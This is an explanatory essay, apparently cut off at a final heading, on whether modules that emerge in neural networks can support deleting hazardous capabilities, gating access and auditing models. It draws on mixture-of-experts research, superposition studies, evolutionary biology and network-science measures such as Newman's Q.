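# Can emergent modularity in neural networks be relied on for capability removal and auditing?

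## What modularity means and what its safety uses require

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that someone can remove, examine or replace without disturbing the rest. Engineers usually build it in deliberately, so a mechanic can change a car's battery without opening the gearbox. In a neural network, no one decides what each part will do. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the network's outputs improve. Modules sometimes form as a by-product, which researchers call emergent modularity. A module here is a part of a network whose units interact more with each other than with the rest, or which serves one function.

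Suppose a language model kept everything it had learned about viruses in one part. A developer worried that someone might use the model to make a pathogen could delete that part and release the rest, or leave it switched on only for vaccine researchers. An outside auditor could inspect that part alone. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a dual-use dilemma in which the knowledge needed to manufacture vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop biological weapons, so a developer who can only release or withhold a whole model has to accept either the risk or the lost benefit. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues trained models with a removable virology module by labelling the training data. A model that wasn't trained that way may or may not contain a comparable part, depending on how such models work inside.

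### Where a module could sit

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. A stack of layers then revises the hidden states, and each layer does this in two steps. First, several attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Then a feed-forward block, or MLP, works on each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, passes that list through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. Each number in the longer list is the activation of one neuron.

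Heads and blocks add to the hidden state rather than overwriting it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the running total as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to, so any component can influence any later one. This is some reason to doubt that a network has cleanly separated modules. It also leaves open what size of part to look for. The five models they studied, with two to four billion parameters each, have 234 to 1,188 heads and blocks but 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

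A transformer of this kind is a dense network, meaning it uses all its parameters on every input. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single feed-forward block in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) describes the standard form of the layer as follows.

1. A component called the router computes a score for each expert from the token's hidden state $x$. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Call the probability of expert $i$ $g_i$.
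2. The router keeps the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities. Call this set $K$.
3. Each chosen expert $E_i$ processes the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighting each by its probability.
4. Many models also have $m$ shared experts $S_j$, which process every token whatever the router does. Their outputs join the sum, which is the layer's output $y$.

$$y = \sum_{i \in K} g_i \, E_i(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} S_j(x)$$

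With four routed experts, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and $k=2$, the output is 0.5 times expert 1's output plus 0.3 times expert 2's output, plus the shared experts' contribution. Experts 3 and 4 do nothing for this token. Each layer selects experts separately for each token. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 127 routed experts and one shared expert per layer, which uses about 1 billion of its 14 billion parameters on any one token. Every token uses the same attention weights, as in a dense model.

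The router is trained along with the rest of the network, and it learns whatever split of the tokens lowers the prediction error. The formula doesn't require each "expert" to specialize in a subject, even though the name suggests it.

Developers also add a term to the training objective that has nothing to do with subject matter. Without it, as *Differentially Private Training of Mixture of Experts Models* (2024) explains, a model can suffer expert collapse: an expert that does well early receives more tokens, so it learns more and receives more still, while others stay untrained. The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss in the form that *Switch Transformers* (2021) made common:

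$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LB}} = n_r \sum_{i=1}^{n_r} \bar f_i \, \bar P_i$$

Here $n_r$ is the number of routed experts, $\bar f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $\bar P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it. The target is an equal share for every expert, $k/n$ of the tokens in the notation of *Skywork-MoE* (2024). Gradient descent cannot minimize the distance from that target directly, because $\bar f_i$ is based on counts and provides no useful gradient. $\bar P_i$ does provide one, and multiplying it by $\bar f_i$ makes training push down hardest on the probabilities of the busiest experts. With four experts and $k=1$, equal use gives a loss of $4 \times 4 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac14 = 1$, while sending every token to one expert with certainty gives 4.

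This loss ignores what the tokens are about, and it can work against the grouping that safety uses require. Developers often compute it over small batches that hold only a few documents. Wang and colleagues point out that the loss then favors spreading a single document's tokens across many experts. As a result, a long article on viral replication trains a large part of the layer.

### Separate parts and separate functions

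Structural modularity is separation in a network's connections or weights, as in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer, which is divided into separate experts. Functional modularity is separation in what each part does when someone uses, removes or alters it. Safety uses need functional modularity, which structural modularity does not guarantee.

In at least one simple case, strong structural modularity does not produce strong specialization. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built small networks from two modules of 25 neurons each. Each module received an image of one handwritten digit. The task required each module to recognize its own digit and exchange roughly one bit with the other about whether the two digits had the same parity. They varied $p$, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were present.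 A standard measure of structural modularity, $Q$, equals $(1-p)/(2(1+p))$ here and cannot exceed 0.5. Even when $Q$ was above 0.4, with fewer than about one in nine of the possible cross-connections present, the modules specialized only weakly. Specialization rose sharply only when $Q$ was near its maximum. These are toy networks and the threshold will not carry over to language models, but specialization was weak even though the task was very easy to divide.

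Min's talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, *Are Mixture-of-Experts Modular?*, addressed the same gap in MoE models. Min argued that these models are modular by design but not functionally modular, meaning that someone can't run only a subset of experts for a given subject.

Modular networks also differ in how each module gets its function. In assigned modularity, the developer fixes each part's function in advance using labelled data, as with the virology module of Roland and colleagues. In emergent modularity, the functions form during training without anyone specifying them. A developer can push a network to form groups without specifying their contents, as Wang and colleagues do by making all tokens in a document draw on a common pool of experts. The resulting modules are still emergent because no labels specify which pool should learn biology. Assigned modules have a known location,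 but someone has to foresee each hazard and label data for it. Emergent modules might cover hazards that nobody thought to label, but developers have to find the modules first and then check what they contain.

### Superposition, and a dispute about it

The main theoretical reason to doubt that clean parts exist is superposition, in which a network can store more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this passage is about viruses". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in very small networks that had to compress several features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but stored all five, each with its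 own direction in the plane, when each was usually absent.

Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so activity in one registers faintly as activity in others, which is called interference. The network can filter out small amounts of interference with a nonlinear function that sets weak signals to zero, and if features seldom occur together, there is little to filter. But if the direction for viral replication shares its neurons with directions for French cooking and tax law, zeroing those neurons cannot remove the virology without damaging the other two subjects.

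Researchers now dispute how much of this happens in real language models. The traditional evidence was that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. But the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that such neurons also arise in models with spare capacity, and that rotating a set of perpendicular features makes neurons look mixed without any crowding. Functions can be separable even when no neuron is specialized. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) test for separability with double dissociation, a method from neuroscience in which damage to one part impairs function A and spares B, and damage to another part does the reverse. In a recurrent network trained on 11 cognitive tasks, they compared two tasks that share no computation. Switching off the neurons most associated with each task gave a dissociation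 score of 0.00. Switching off directions after the best rotation gave 0.37, and allowing a more general linear transformation gave 0.47. So the part to delete may be a set of directions spread across many neurons, which a search over individual neurons would miss.

In October 2026 Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, and reports that dense and MoE models look similar. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.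 inneratom-ai (2026) disputed this picture in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measuring how many neurons a model must keep on each token to limit the rise in its prediction error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the number grew from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. In two MoE models, much of the apparent tidiness of expert neurons came from the router sorting tokens beforehand.

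If the optimists are right that each neuron has one meaning, models would be easier to read, but that alone would not create a virology module. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though those neurons mostly represent related concepts. A neuron that cleanly represents proteins is useful for virology and for the rest of biochemistry. This overlap between what the unwanted and wanted capabilities rely on is called entanglement, and it does not go away when every neuron has one meaning.

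### Four requirements

A module that is good enough for a safety use has to meet some or all of four requirements.

**Completeness** means that the module holds all of the capability, so nothing outside it can produce the same behaviour. It is easy to confuse with sufficiency, which means only that the module can produce the behaviour on its own. In an invented model with eight experts, experts 1 and 2 have learned enough virology to answer a set of four-option virology questions, and experts 5 and 6 have learned enough from other documents to answer them too.

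| Experts left running | Virology score (invented) |
|---|---|
| All eight | 80% |
| Only 1 and 2 | 78% |
| Only 5 and 6 | 77% |
| All except 1 and 2 | 79% |
| All except 5 and 6 | 79% |
| Only 3, 4, 7 and 8 | 25%, the same as guessing |

Deleting experts 1 and 2 lowers the score by one point, even though a developer who keeps only those two and sees 78% might well conclude that they are the virology module. Searching by deletion does not necessarily help either, because switching off one pair at a time will make neither pair seem to matter.

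The confusion arises in practice because a natural way to study a group of experts is to keep it and discard the rest. Wang and colleagues kept a quarter of the experts in their model and lost about one percentage point on subject benchmarks, compared with more than ten for a standard MoE model. This is good evidence that the retained experts are sufficient, but it doesn't show what the other three quarters could do without them.

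Backups of this kind occur in real networks. Researchers who study circuits, the small sets of components responsible for a behaviour, call the phenomenon self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes a well-known case in which ablating (switching off) the attention heads that normally supply a name in a sentence activates a backup head. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this effect by removing the primary circuit and then looking for components that have become more important. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) explains that a complete circuit, which contains every parameter that affects the behaviour, is both sufficient and necessary for it, but a sufficient circuit is not necessary if other parameters can recreate the behaviour.

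**Selectivity** means that the module holds little besides the target capability. Li and Subramani located the attention heads and feed-forward blocks most responsible for each of six tasks, including addition and school science questions, and switched off each task's set, or circuit. Removing a task's own circuit hurt that task more than removing another task's circuit did, by only 0.7 percentage points under one method of locating components and by 5.4 points under the other. The circuits consisted largely of the same feed-forward blocks. Circuits made of individual neurons were far more selective.

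**Durability** means that the loss lasts. Anyone who holds a model's weights can train it further, and a capability that is merely suppressed may come back after a few examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the methods they tested for making a trained model forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. No removal can be strictly permanent, since a model can learn virology from scratch. Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery, given enough data and computing power, even in models that never saw the subject in training. A reasonable standard is that relearning should take about as much data and computing power as such a model would need to learn the subject for the first time.

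**Stability** means that the module stays the same across inputs and through later training. Li and Subramani took the components that recur in at least half of a task's examples and measured how much of each example's circuit they make up. The median was 88.6% for heads and blocks under one method, and 3.9% for neurons. But only the neurons were selective, so it is hard to choose a scale at which to cut, because neither scale was both stable and selective. In the one model they followed through pretraining, OLMo-2-1B, the reuse of components across examples was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and declined afterwards.

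### What each use needs

Deletion before a public release is the most demanding case. It must be complete and durable, because the developer gives up control of the weights and anyone can probe or retrain them. Selectivity determines how much other capability is lost, and a developer might knowingly accept some loss, such as a little immunology, to remove the virology. The module must also be stable across inputs. A module located with English exam questions has to cover laboratory protocols and questions in Chinese as well. Once the module is deleted, its stability through later training matters less, and the concern becomes whether the deletion is durable.

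Access control means serving the same model with the module on for some users and off for others. It needs completeness and selectivity for the same reasons deletion does. It also needs sufficiency, which deletion does not, because the module and the shared remainder must together work well for the people allowed to use the module. Durability matters less while the weights stay on the developer's servers, unless customers can fine-tune the model. Stability through later training matters more, because the developer will keep updating the model and the switch has to keep controlling the same capability.

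Auditing does not require durability because it removes nothing. An auditor mainly needs stability, so that a description of a module based on one set of inputs still holds on the next set and after the next update. Selectivity reduces false alarms. The need for completeness depends on what the auditor wants to conclude. Wang and colleagues suggest watching for mismatches, such as a mathematics question that strongly activates experts associated with creative writing, and an auditor can detect some of these even with an incomplete module. But if the virology module is incomplete, the auditor cannot infer from its inactivity that the model did not draw on virology. In the invented model above, an auditor watching experts 1 and 2 would see no activity while experts 5 and 6 produced the answer.

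## What evolutionary biology says about when modules form

Modularity is common in living things, which nobody designed, so biologists have long studied how it emerges. Hearts, livers and eyes each have their own function, as do many groups of interacting genes. If the causes of modularity in organisms have counterparts in neural network training, knowing them could help a developer predict whether a virology module is likely to form.

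*Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* sorts the proposed causes of modularity into two classes. In the first, modules spread because they benefit the organism, for instance by making it more robust or quicker to adapt. In the second, they are a side effect of other processes, such as the way genes get copied. In *The road to modularity*, Wagner, Pavlicev and Cheverud (2007) wrote that the main open problem in the field was whether natural selection or biased mutation explains modularity.

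### Stable parts and contained side effects

An early argument for modular systems is that they take less time to build when work is interrupted. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and whenever the phone rings, the unfinished watch falls apart. Hora joins parts into stable subassemblies of ten, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. Hora completes 111 assemblies per watch, but an interruption never destroys more than one small assembly.

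The difference is enormous. If each step has a probability $p$ of interruption, finishing $n$ steps in a row takes an average of

$$\frac{(1-p)^{-n}-1}{p}$$

steps, including the wasted ones. With $p=0.01$, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch and Hora needs about 1,200, which is roughly 2,000 times fewer. (Simon's rougher arithmetic gave about 4,000.) Simon concluded that the complex systems we see are mostly hierarchies of stable parts, because other kinds would not have had time to evolve. Simon called such systems nearly decomposable: interactions within a part are stronger than interactions between parts, so in the short run each part behaves almost independently.

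This argument has little bearing on pretraining. Gradient descent keeps all the weights after a bad step and adjusts them again, so it has no equivalent of the watch falling apart. Near-decomposability also allows weak interactions between parts, which may be enough to carry a dangerous capability.

Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, looked instead at the side effects of mutations. A gene is pleiotropic if it affects several traits. Suppose a random mutation has an even chance of harming each trait it affects. A mutation that affects ten traits leaves all of them unharmed about one time in a thousand, while one that affects two leaves both unharmed a quarter of the time. So if each gene mainly affects traits that serve one function, evolution can improve that function without constantly breaking others. Biologists call this capacity to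 produce useful variation evolvability. In Wagner and Altenberg's example, changing where the fruit-fly gene *eyeless* is active can make eyes grow in new places on the body, and the parts of each eye still fit together.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. Welch and Waxman (2003), in *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity*, studied a model in which organisms with more traits adapt more slowly, and found that restricting each mutation to a subset of traits reduced this disadvantage only to a limited extent. Evolvability also brings its benefits in later generations, so selection for it is indirect. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, doubt that such selection is strong enough to explain how modular nature is.

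In a neural network, the counterpart of a pleiotropic gene is a weight that affects many behaviours. Gradient descent estimates how each weight affects the total error on a batch of text, including any harm to other subjects in the batch, and then adjusts all the weights together, rather than trying random changes one at a time. Changes to other weights in the same step can therefore offset one weight's side effects. This makes shared weights much less of a handicap in training than shared genes are in evolution, so this theory gives only weak grounds for expecting modules in a pretrained model.

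### Goals that change but share subproblems

Kashtan and Alon proposed that modules form when the environment keeps changing so that each new goal combines the same subproblems differently. Biologists call these modularly varying goals. Kashtan and Alon tested the idea on logic circuits and very small neural networks in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005). They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly copies the better candidates in a population, making random changes to the copies.

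The neural networks received input from an artificial retina four pixels wide and two pixels high. Either half could contain a pattern of interest. In the control condition, the goal was always to report whether there was a pattern on both sides. The networks evolved to do this, but they were not modular. In the other condition, the goal switched every few generations between "both sides" and "either side". These networks evolved one module for each half of the retina and a small final part that combined the two signals. After a switch, only the final part had to change.

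Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, later studied the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly. A toy example shows why changing goals might help. Suppose a network computes $ax_1 + bx_2$, and the first goal is to output 1 when both inputs are 1. Any $a$ and $b$ that sum to 1 will do, and nearly all of these solutions mix the inputs. Suppose the second goal is to output 1 when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, which requires $a - b = 1$. Only $a=1$, $b=0$ meets both goals, and with these values the output depends only on the first input. A population that has found this solution does not need to change when the goal switches.

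Experiments on whether alternating goals produce modularity have had mixed results, and the effect seems to be real but sensitive to the setup. A team at the 2022 AI Safety Camp tried to repeat the retina experiment and reported in *Introduction*, the opening post of a series on modularity, that the replication had mostly failed. Their networks were tangled under both fixed and alternating goals, across many mutation rates, population sizes and selection strategies, though the replication was not exact because they used a simpler rule for choosing parents. They suggested that repeating one switch many times may favour a tangled network that happens to be tuned to that switch, and proposed drawing from a large set of goals that share subproblems, never using the same goal twice. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* also reports simulations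 with alternating targets in which modularity did not increase for any combination of parameters. However, Clune and colleagues did get modular networks from alternating goals on the retina task, provided the goals changed quickly enough.

In *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007) found that bacterial species from more variable environments tend to have more modular metabolisms. They also describe how, in simulations with a constant goal, even a network that starts out modular soon evolves connections that make it fitter and less modular.

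Ordinary pretraining has a fixed goal, predicting the next token. The documents resemble the AI Safety Camp team's proposal in one respect, because they combine grammar, arithmetic and biology in ways that rarely repeat exactly. But developers shuffle the documents, so each update averages over many subjects, and training never covers virology for a long period and then tax law for another.

Long periods of that kind may matter. In *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, Sandbrink (2024) trained networks by gradient descent on tasks that arrived in blocks. Each network had gates that could turn sets of weights up or down. When the gates learned faster than the weights and could take only nonnegative, bounded values, the weights formed task-specific modules. The networks also learned to switch tasks faster when the blocks were longer. The router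 in an MoE model also produces nonnegative, bounded values, but it normally learns at about the same rate as the experts and from shuffled data. The document-level expert pools of Wang and colleagues are closer to blocks because they keep the same group of experts for a whole document.

A different theory fits pretraining better because it doesn't require goals to change. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) argued in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* that modules can arise when one set of genes must produce different patterns of activity under different conditions, as in the different tissues of one body. New patterns have to form while the old ones survive, and modules keep them from interfering with each other. A language model is in a similar position because one set of weights has to handle both a recipe and a virology paper, and the context determines which behaviour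 is needed.

Yet a varied task does not reliably produce modules under gradient descent. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained a network on a task that was as easy to divide as possible. The network had to output a different function of each of four independent numbers, so the ideal solution was four separate channels. With three hidden layers of 32 neurons and ordinary training, the network instead mixed the four inputs in its early layers and unmixed them in the later ones. In the one-layer toy example above, exposure to both goals was enough to force the modular solution. A deeper network has many more ways to mix signals and recover them later, and modular solutions are a tiny fraction of those that work.

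### The cost of connections

Connections in a brain take up space, use energy and delay signals. Clune and colleagues tested whether selection for less wiring could produce modules as a by-product, without a changing environment. They evolved networks on the same kind of eight-pixel retina, with the fixed goal of reporting whether both sides contained an object.

The networks had three hidden layers with at most eight, four and two nodes. Each condition had 50 trials, and each trial started from random networks and evolved a population of 1,000 for 25,000 generations. In the control condition, selection depended only on the share of the 256 possible images that a network classified correctly. In the other condition, it also favoured a lower connection cost, defined as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. This second objective counted only 25% of the time, because survival presumably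 depends more on performance than on wiring.

To measure evolvability, they then took networks that had reached perfect performance and changed the goal once, from "both sides" to "either side" or the reverse. In the results below, $Q$ is the standard modularity score, which compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected by chance.

| Result | With connection cost | Performance alone |
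|---|---|---|
| Median modularity, $Q$ | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Median share of images classified correctly | 100% | 98% |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 56% | 0% |
| Median generations to adapt, "both" to "either" | 3 | 65 |
| Median generations to adapt, "either" to "both" | 12 | 222.5 |

Several control experiments support the role of connection cost. Replacing the cost with a random second objective did not have the same effect, but basing it on the number of connections instead of their length did. The networks became neither sparser nor more modular when mutations were ten times more likely to remove a connection than to add one. A search for the best network at each combination of cost and modularity found perfect performers throughout the range. Because non-modular networks can also do the task perfectly, selection for performance alone does not favor modularity.

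A high modularity score ($Q$) did not guarantee that the modules matched the subproblems a person would have chosen. The task divides neatly into left and right, and selection favoured low connection costs for 25,000 generations, but in 44% of trials the best division of the network did not put the left and right inputs in separate modules. Connection costs also raised modularity, though by less, on a task that required information from all parts of the retina and had no natural division. A developer could therefore find well-separated modules that correspond to no particular subject.

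Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, extended the result with simulations in which connection costs also produced hierarchies of modules, and hierarchy sped up adaptation even after controlling for modularity. But *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) reports a case where networks with lower costs were not more modular. In networks evolved to forecast chaotic systems, selection for accuracy kept modularity within a narrow band and reduced the cost within that band.

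Ordinary pretraining doesn't penalize long-distance connections. Every neuron in a layer can connect to every number in the hidden state, and the order of the neurons is arbitrary. Pretraining usually does include weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights, but this doesn't discourage mixing. If a signal leaves one neuron through a connection of weight 1, spreading it evenly over two neurons with weights of about 0.71 gives the same sum of squares, since $0.71^2 + 0.71^2 \approx 1$. $L_1$ regularization, which penalizes the absolute values of the weights, does discourage mixing, because the same change raises the total from 1 to about 1.41.

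Qian and colleagues derived the same point from noise. They added random noise to each neuron's activation $h_i$ during training, with a variance proportional to $|h_i|^\alpha$. In a network with one hidden layer, the noise raises the expected error by

$$\Delta L = \sigma^2 \sum_{i,j} W_{ji}^2 \, |h_i|^\alpha$$

where $W_{ji}$ is the weight from hidden neuron $i$ to output $j$ and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. If $\alpha = 0$, the noise is equally strong everywhere and the formula reduces to weight decay. Networks trained this way did not become modular. With $\alpha = 1$ or $2$, a weight costs more when the neuron feeding it is more active, and the four separate channels appeared.

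Stronger noise made the channels clearer but the predictions worse, and the amount of training data needed grew exponentially with the number of independent parts in the task. Dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, adds noise of roughly the $\alpha = 2$ kind, but developers often leave it out when they pretrain large language models. The closest thing to a connection cost in current models may be the MoE router's limit of $k$ experts per token, although the selected experts may also be used for other subjects.

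### Brain-inspired modular training

In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) directly tested connection costs in networks trained by gradient descent, using a three-step method called brain-inspired modular training.

1. It assigns every neuron a position in space, although the positions have no effect on what the network computes.
2. It adds a penalty to the training objective for each connection, equal to the connection's length times the absolute value of its weight:

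$$\ell = \ell^{\text{pred}} + \lambda \left( \sum d_{ijk} \, |w_{ijk}| + \ell^{b} \right)$$

Here $\ell^{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary prediction error, $w_{ijk}$ is the weight between neuron $j$ in one layer and neuron $k$ in the next, $d_{ijk}$ is the distance between them, $\ell^b$ is a similar penalty on the neurons' bias terms, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalties.

3. At intervals it swaps the positions of two neurons in a layer if that shortens the wiring. A swap leaves the network's output unchanged, but it can free the network from arrangements that gradient descent could not escape through small steps.

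When the network had to compute two formulas with no inputs in common, it split into two parallel parts, one for each formula. In another regression task, $L_1$ regularization alone made the network sparse but not modular, while adding the distance penalty and swaps produced two visible modules. Part of that gain is visual, since moving a neuron on a diagram doesn't change its connections. Performance usually got only slightly worse. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, although the error on one formula rose about tenfold, from a very low level.

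The most useful experiment for judging deletion is on modular addition. The network had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Training produced three clearly separate modules, and the full network scored 100%. Removing one module cut accuracy to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module. Liu and colleagues concluded that the modules cooperate in something like a majority vote. All three worked on the same problem, so a developer could not remove a separate skill by deleting one of them. No module held the whole ability either, because the remaining two always scored much better than random guessing, which would get under 2%.

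Adding random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights also changed the final wiring considerably, though the modules mostly stayed in the same places. A description of one trained network might therefore not apply to another trained in nearly the same way.

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applied a connection cost to agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. In simple navigation games, the agents developed separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement. At higher costs, they used only information about the goal, and beyond a threshold their performance collapsed.

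These results show that gradient descent can produce modules when developers add the right pressure. Liu and colleagues also applied the method to a small transformer, but all their tasks were small enough to run on a laptop processor within two hours. They say it is unclear whether the method works at larger scales.

### Modules that nobody selected for

Solé and Valverde argue that modules can arise without benefiting the organism. Genomes grow partly by duplication. When a gene is copied, the copy starts with the same interaction partners as the original, and the two then gradually lose and gain connections. Repeated copying leaves clusters of genes that share many partners, and these clusters look like modules even if selection never favoured them.

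Some MoE models also begin with duplication. The experts in Skywork-MoE started as copies of the feed-forward blocks in a trained dense model, then diverged through further training. Such experts are structurally separate from the start but initially contain the same knowledge. Unless training removes this overlap, deleting one expert will leave copies of its knowledge in others.

The form of mutations may also matter. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares mutations that add a random number to the strength of an interaction with mutations that multiply the strength by a random number. When the goals were modular, multiplication produced modular structure and addition did not. This is because multiplying a number near zero leaves it near zero, so weak connections tend to stay weak, while addition keeps pushing them away from zero.

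Gradient descent adds its updates to the weights, so by this account it should not favour modules. The comparison is imperfect, because the size of an update can depend on other weights. If a signal passes through two weights in a row, $w_1$ and $w_2$, the gradient for $w_1$ is proportional to $w_2$, so a path on which both are near zero changes slowly. Deep networks may therefore have a weak multiplicative effect, but the tangled solutions that Qian and colleagues report suggest that it isn't enough to produce modules.

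### Where the analogy fails

Evolution and gradient descent can reach different solutions even with the same network. In *Multi-Behavioral Evolved Substrates Through Neuromodulation and Activation Selection*, Claret, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) evolved networks on parity tasks, which ask whether the number of active inputs is odd. With one common class of activation function, the evolved networks never scored above 75%, whatever the size of the network or the population. Gradient descent reached 100% on the same architecture. Some biological modules may exist because evolution could not have found a non-modular solution. Gradient descent doesn't have that difficulty, so networks trained with it lack one possible cause of modularity.

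It is also unclear which biological process pretraining should be compared with. Qian and colleagues note that much of the brain's modular organization appears early in development, guided by evolved processes. An animal then learns with a brain that already has modules. If pretraining is more like that learning than like evolution, the developers' choice of architecture and training method is the counterpart of evolution, and the biological evidence favours building modules in over waiting for them to appear.

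Biological modules are also less separate than deletion requires. Wagner and colleagues define them as *relatively* autonomous, and in Wagner and Altenberg's scheme, genes only *preferentially* affect traits within one module. An eye depends on nerves and nutrients that serve the rest of the body. A heart is as clear a module as any, but an animal cannot live without it. Organisms need parts that can change without too much disruption, which is a weaker requirement than parts that can be removed without affecting anything else.

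Ease of adaptation can make deletion less effective. In Kashtan and Alon's account, the detectors for the left and right sides stay in place when the goal changes, and only the part that combines them needs to be rebuilt. If a developer removed a dangerous behaviour by deleting such a combining part, the underlying skills would remain, and a little retraining could reconnect them. Clune and colleagues' networks adapted to a new goal much faster if they had evolved with a connection cost. That experiment did not involve deletion, but it suggests that a modular network could recover a lost behaviour sooner than a less modular one, unless the deletion also removed the skills that the behaviour was built from.

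## Measuring modularity in a trained network

Theory gives only weak reasons to expect modules in a pretrained model, so a developer who wants to use them has to look for them in that particular model. The connections are the natural place to start, because analysing them requires no test data and no decision about which capability to look for.

### Newman's Q

The score $Q$, which Clune and colleagues used on their evolved networks, comes from network science. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, starts from the problem that simply counting the connections between groups rewards useless divisions. If every node goes into one group, there are no connections between groups at all. A good division has fewer connections between groups than chance would produce. $Q$ is therefore the fraction of connections that fall inside groups, minus the fraction expected in a random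 network whose nodes have the same degrees (numbers of connections):

$$Q = \sum_{s} \left( \frac{l_s}{L} - \frac{d_s^2}{4L^2} \right)$$

The sum runs over the groups. $L$ is the number of connections in the network, $l_s$ is the number inside group $s$, and $d_s$ is the total degree of that group's nodes.

Two triangles joined by one edge have seven edges in total, three of them inside each triangle, and the degrees in each triangle add up to 7. With each triangle as a group, the modularity score is $Q = 2(3/7 - 1/4) = 0.357$. A second edge between the triangles lowers this to $2(3/8 - 1/4) = 0.25$. Treating the whole network as one group gives 0 in either case. The highest possible score for $g$ groups of equal size is $1 - 1/g$, so 0.45 is close to the maximum for two groups (0.5) but only half the maximum for ten (0.9).

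An analyst usually doesn't know the groups in advance, so they search for the division with the highest $Q$. Newman's method approximates that division using the leading eigenvector of a matrix that records, for each pair of nodes, the actual minus the expected number of connections. It leaves a network whole if the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Newman tried it on the friendships in a karate club that later split in two over a dispute, and the method recovered the split exactly.

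But searching for the best division inflates the score, because there are so many possible divisions that some will look good by luck. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, by Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, considers a random network of 200 nodes in which each pair has a 2% chance of being connected. An arbitrary division into seven equal groups puts about 8 connections inside each group. The best division typically puts about 36 inside each, which gives a $Q$ of about 0.49. That is higher than the median of 0.42 in Clune and colleagues' modular networks, even though the random network has no built-in modules. (This doesn't undermine Clune and colleagues' conclusion, because they compared $Q$ with that of networks evolved without a connection cost.) A raw $Q$ therefore means little until it is compared with the $Q$ that the same search finds in random networks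 of the same size and density, or in shuffled versions of the network itself.

The score can also hide small modules. Merging two groups $A$ and $B$ changes $Q$ by

$$\Delta Q = \frac{l_{AB}}{L} - \frac{d_A d_B}{2L^2}$$

where $l_{AB}$ is the number of connections between them. If a single connection joins them and each has a total degree of $K$, merging raises $Q$ whenever $K$ is less than $\sqrt{2L}$. The review *Community detection in graphs* (2009) gives this threshold, and Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, show that the problem arises even when the modules are unambiguous. The two triangles are an example. If they sit in a larger network with 25 or more edges in total, $Q$ is higher with both triangles in one group, even if none of the other edges touches them. With a million connections, the threshold is a total degree of about 1,400. A small virology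 module could disappear into a larger biology one.

Finally, the division with the highest $Q$ rarely scores much higher than the best alternatives. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, found that networks typically have exponentially many distinct high-scoring divisions. In three real metabolic networks, these divisions differed in which nodes they assigned to the largest modules. An analyst who wants to delete a module needs to know exactly which nodes belong to it, and maximizing $Q$ may not determine that.

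### From a neural network to a graph

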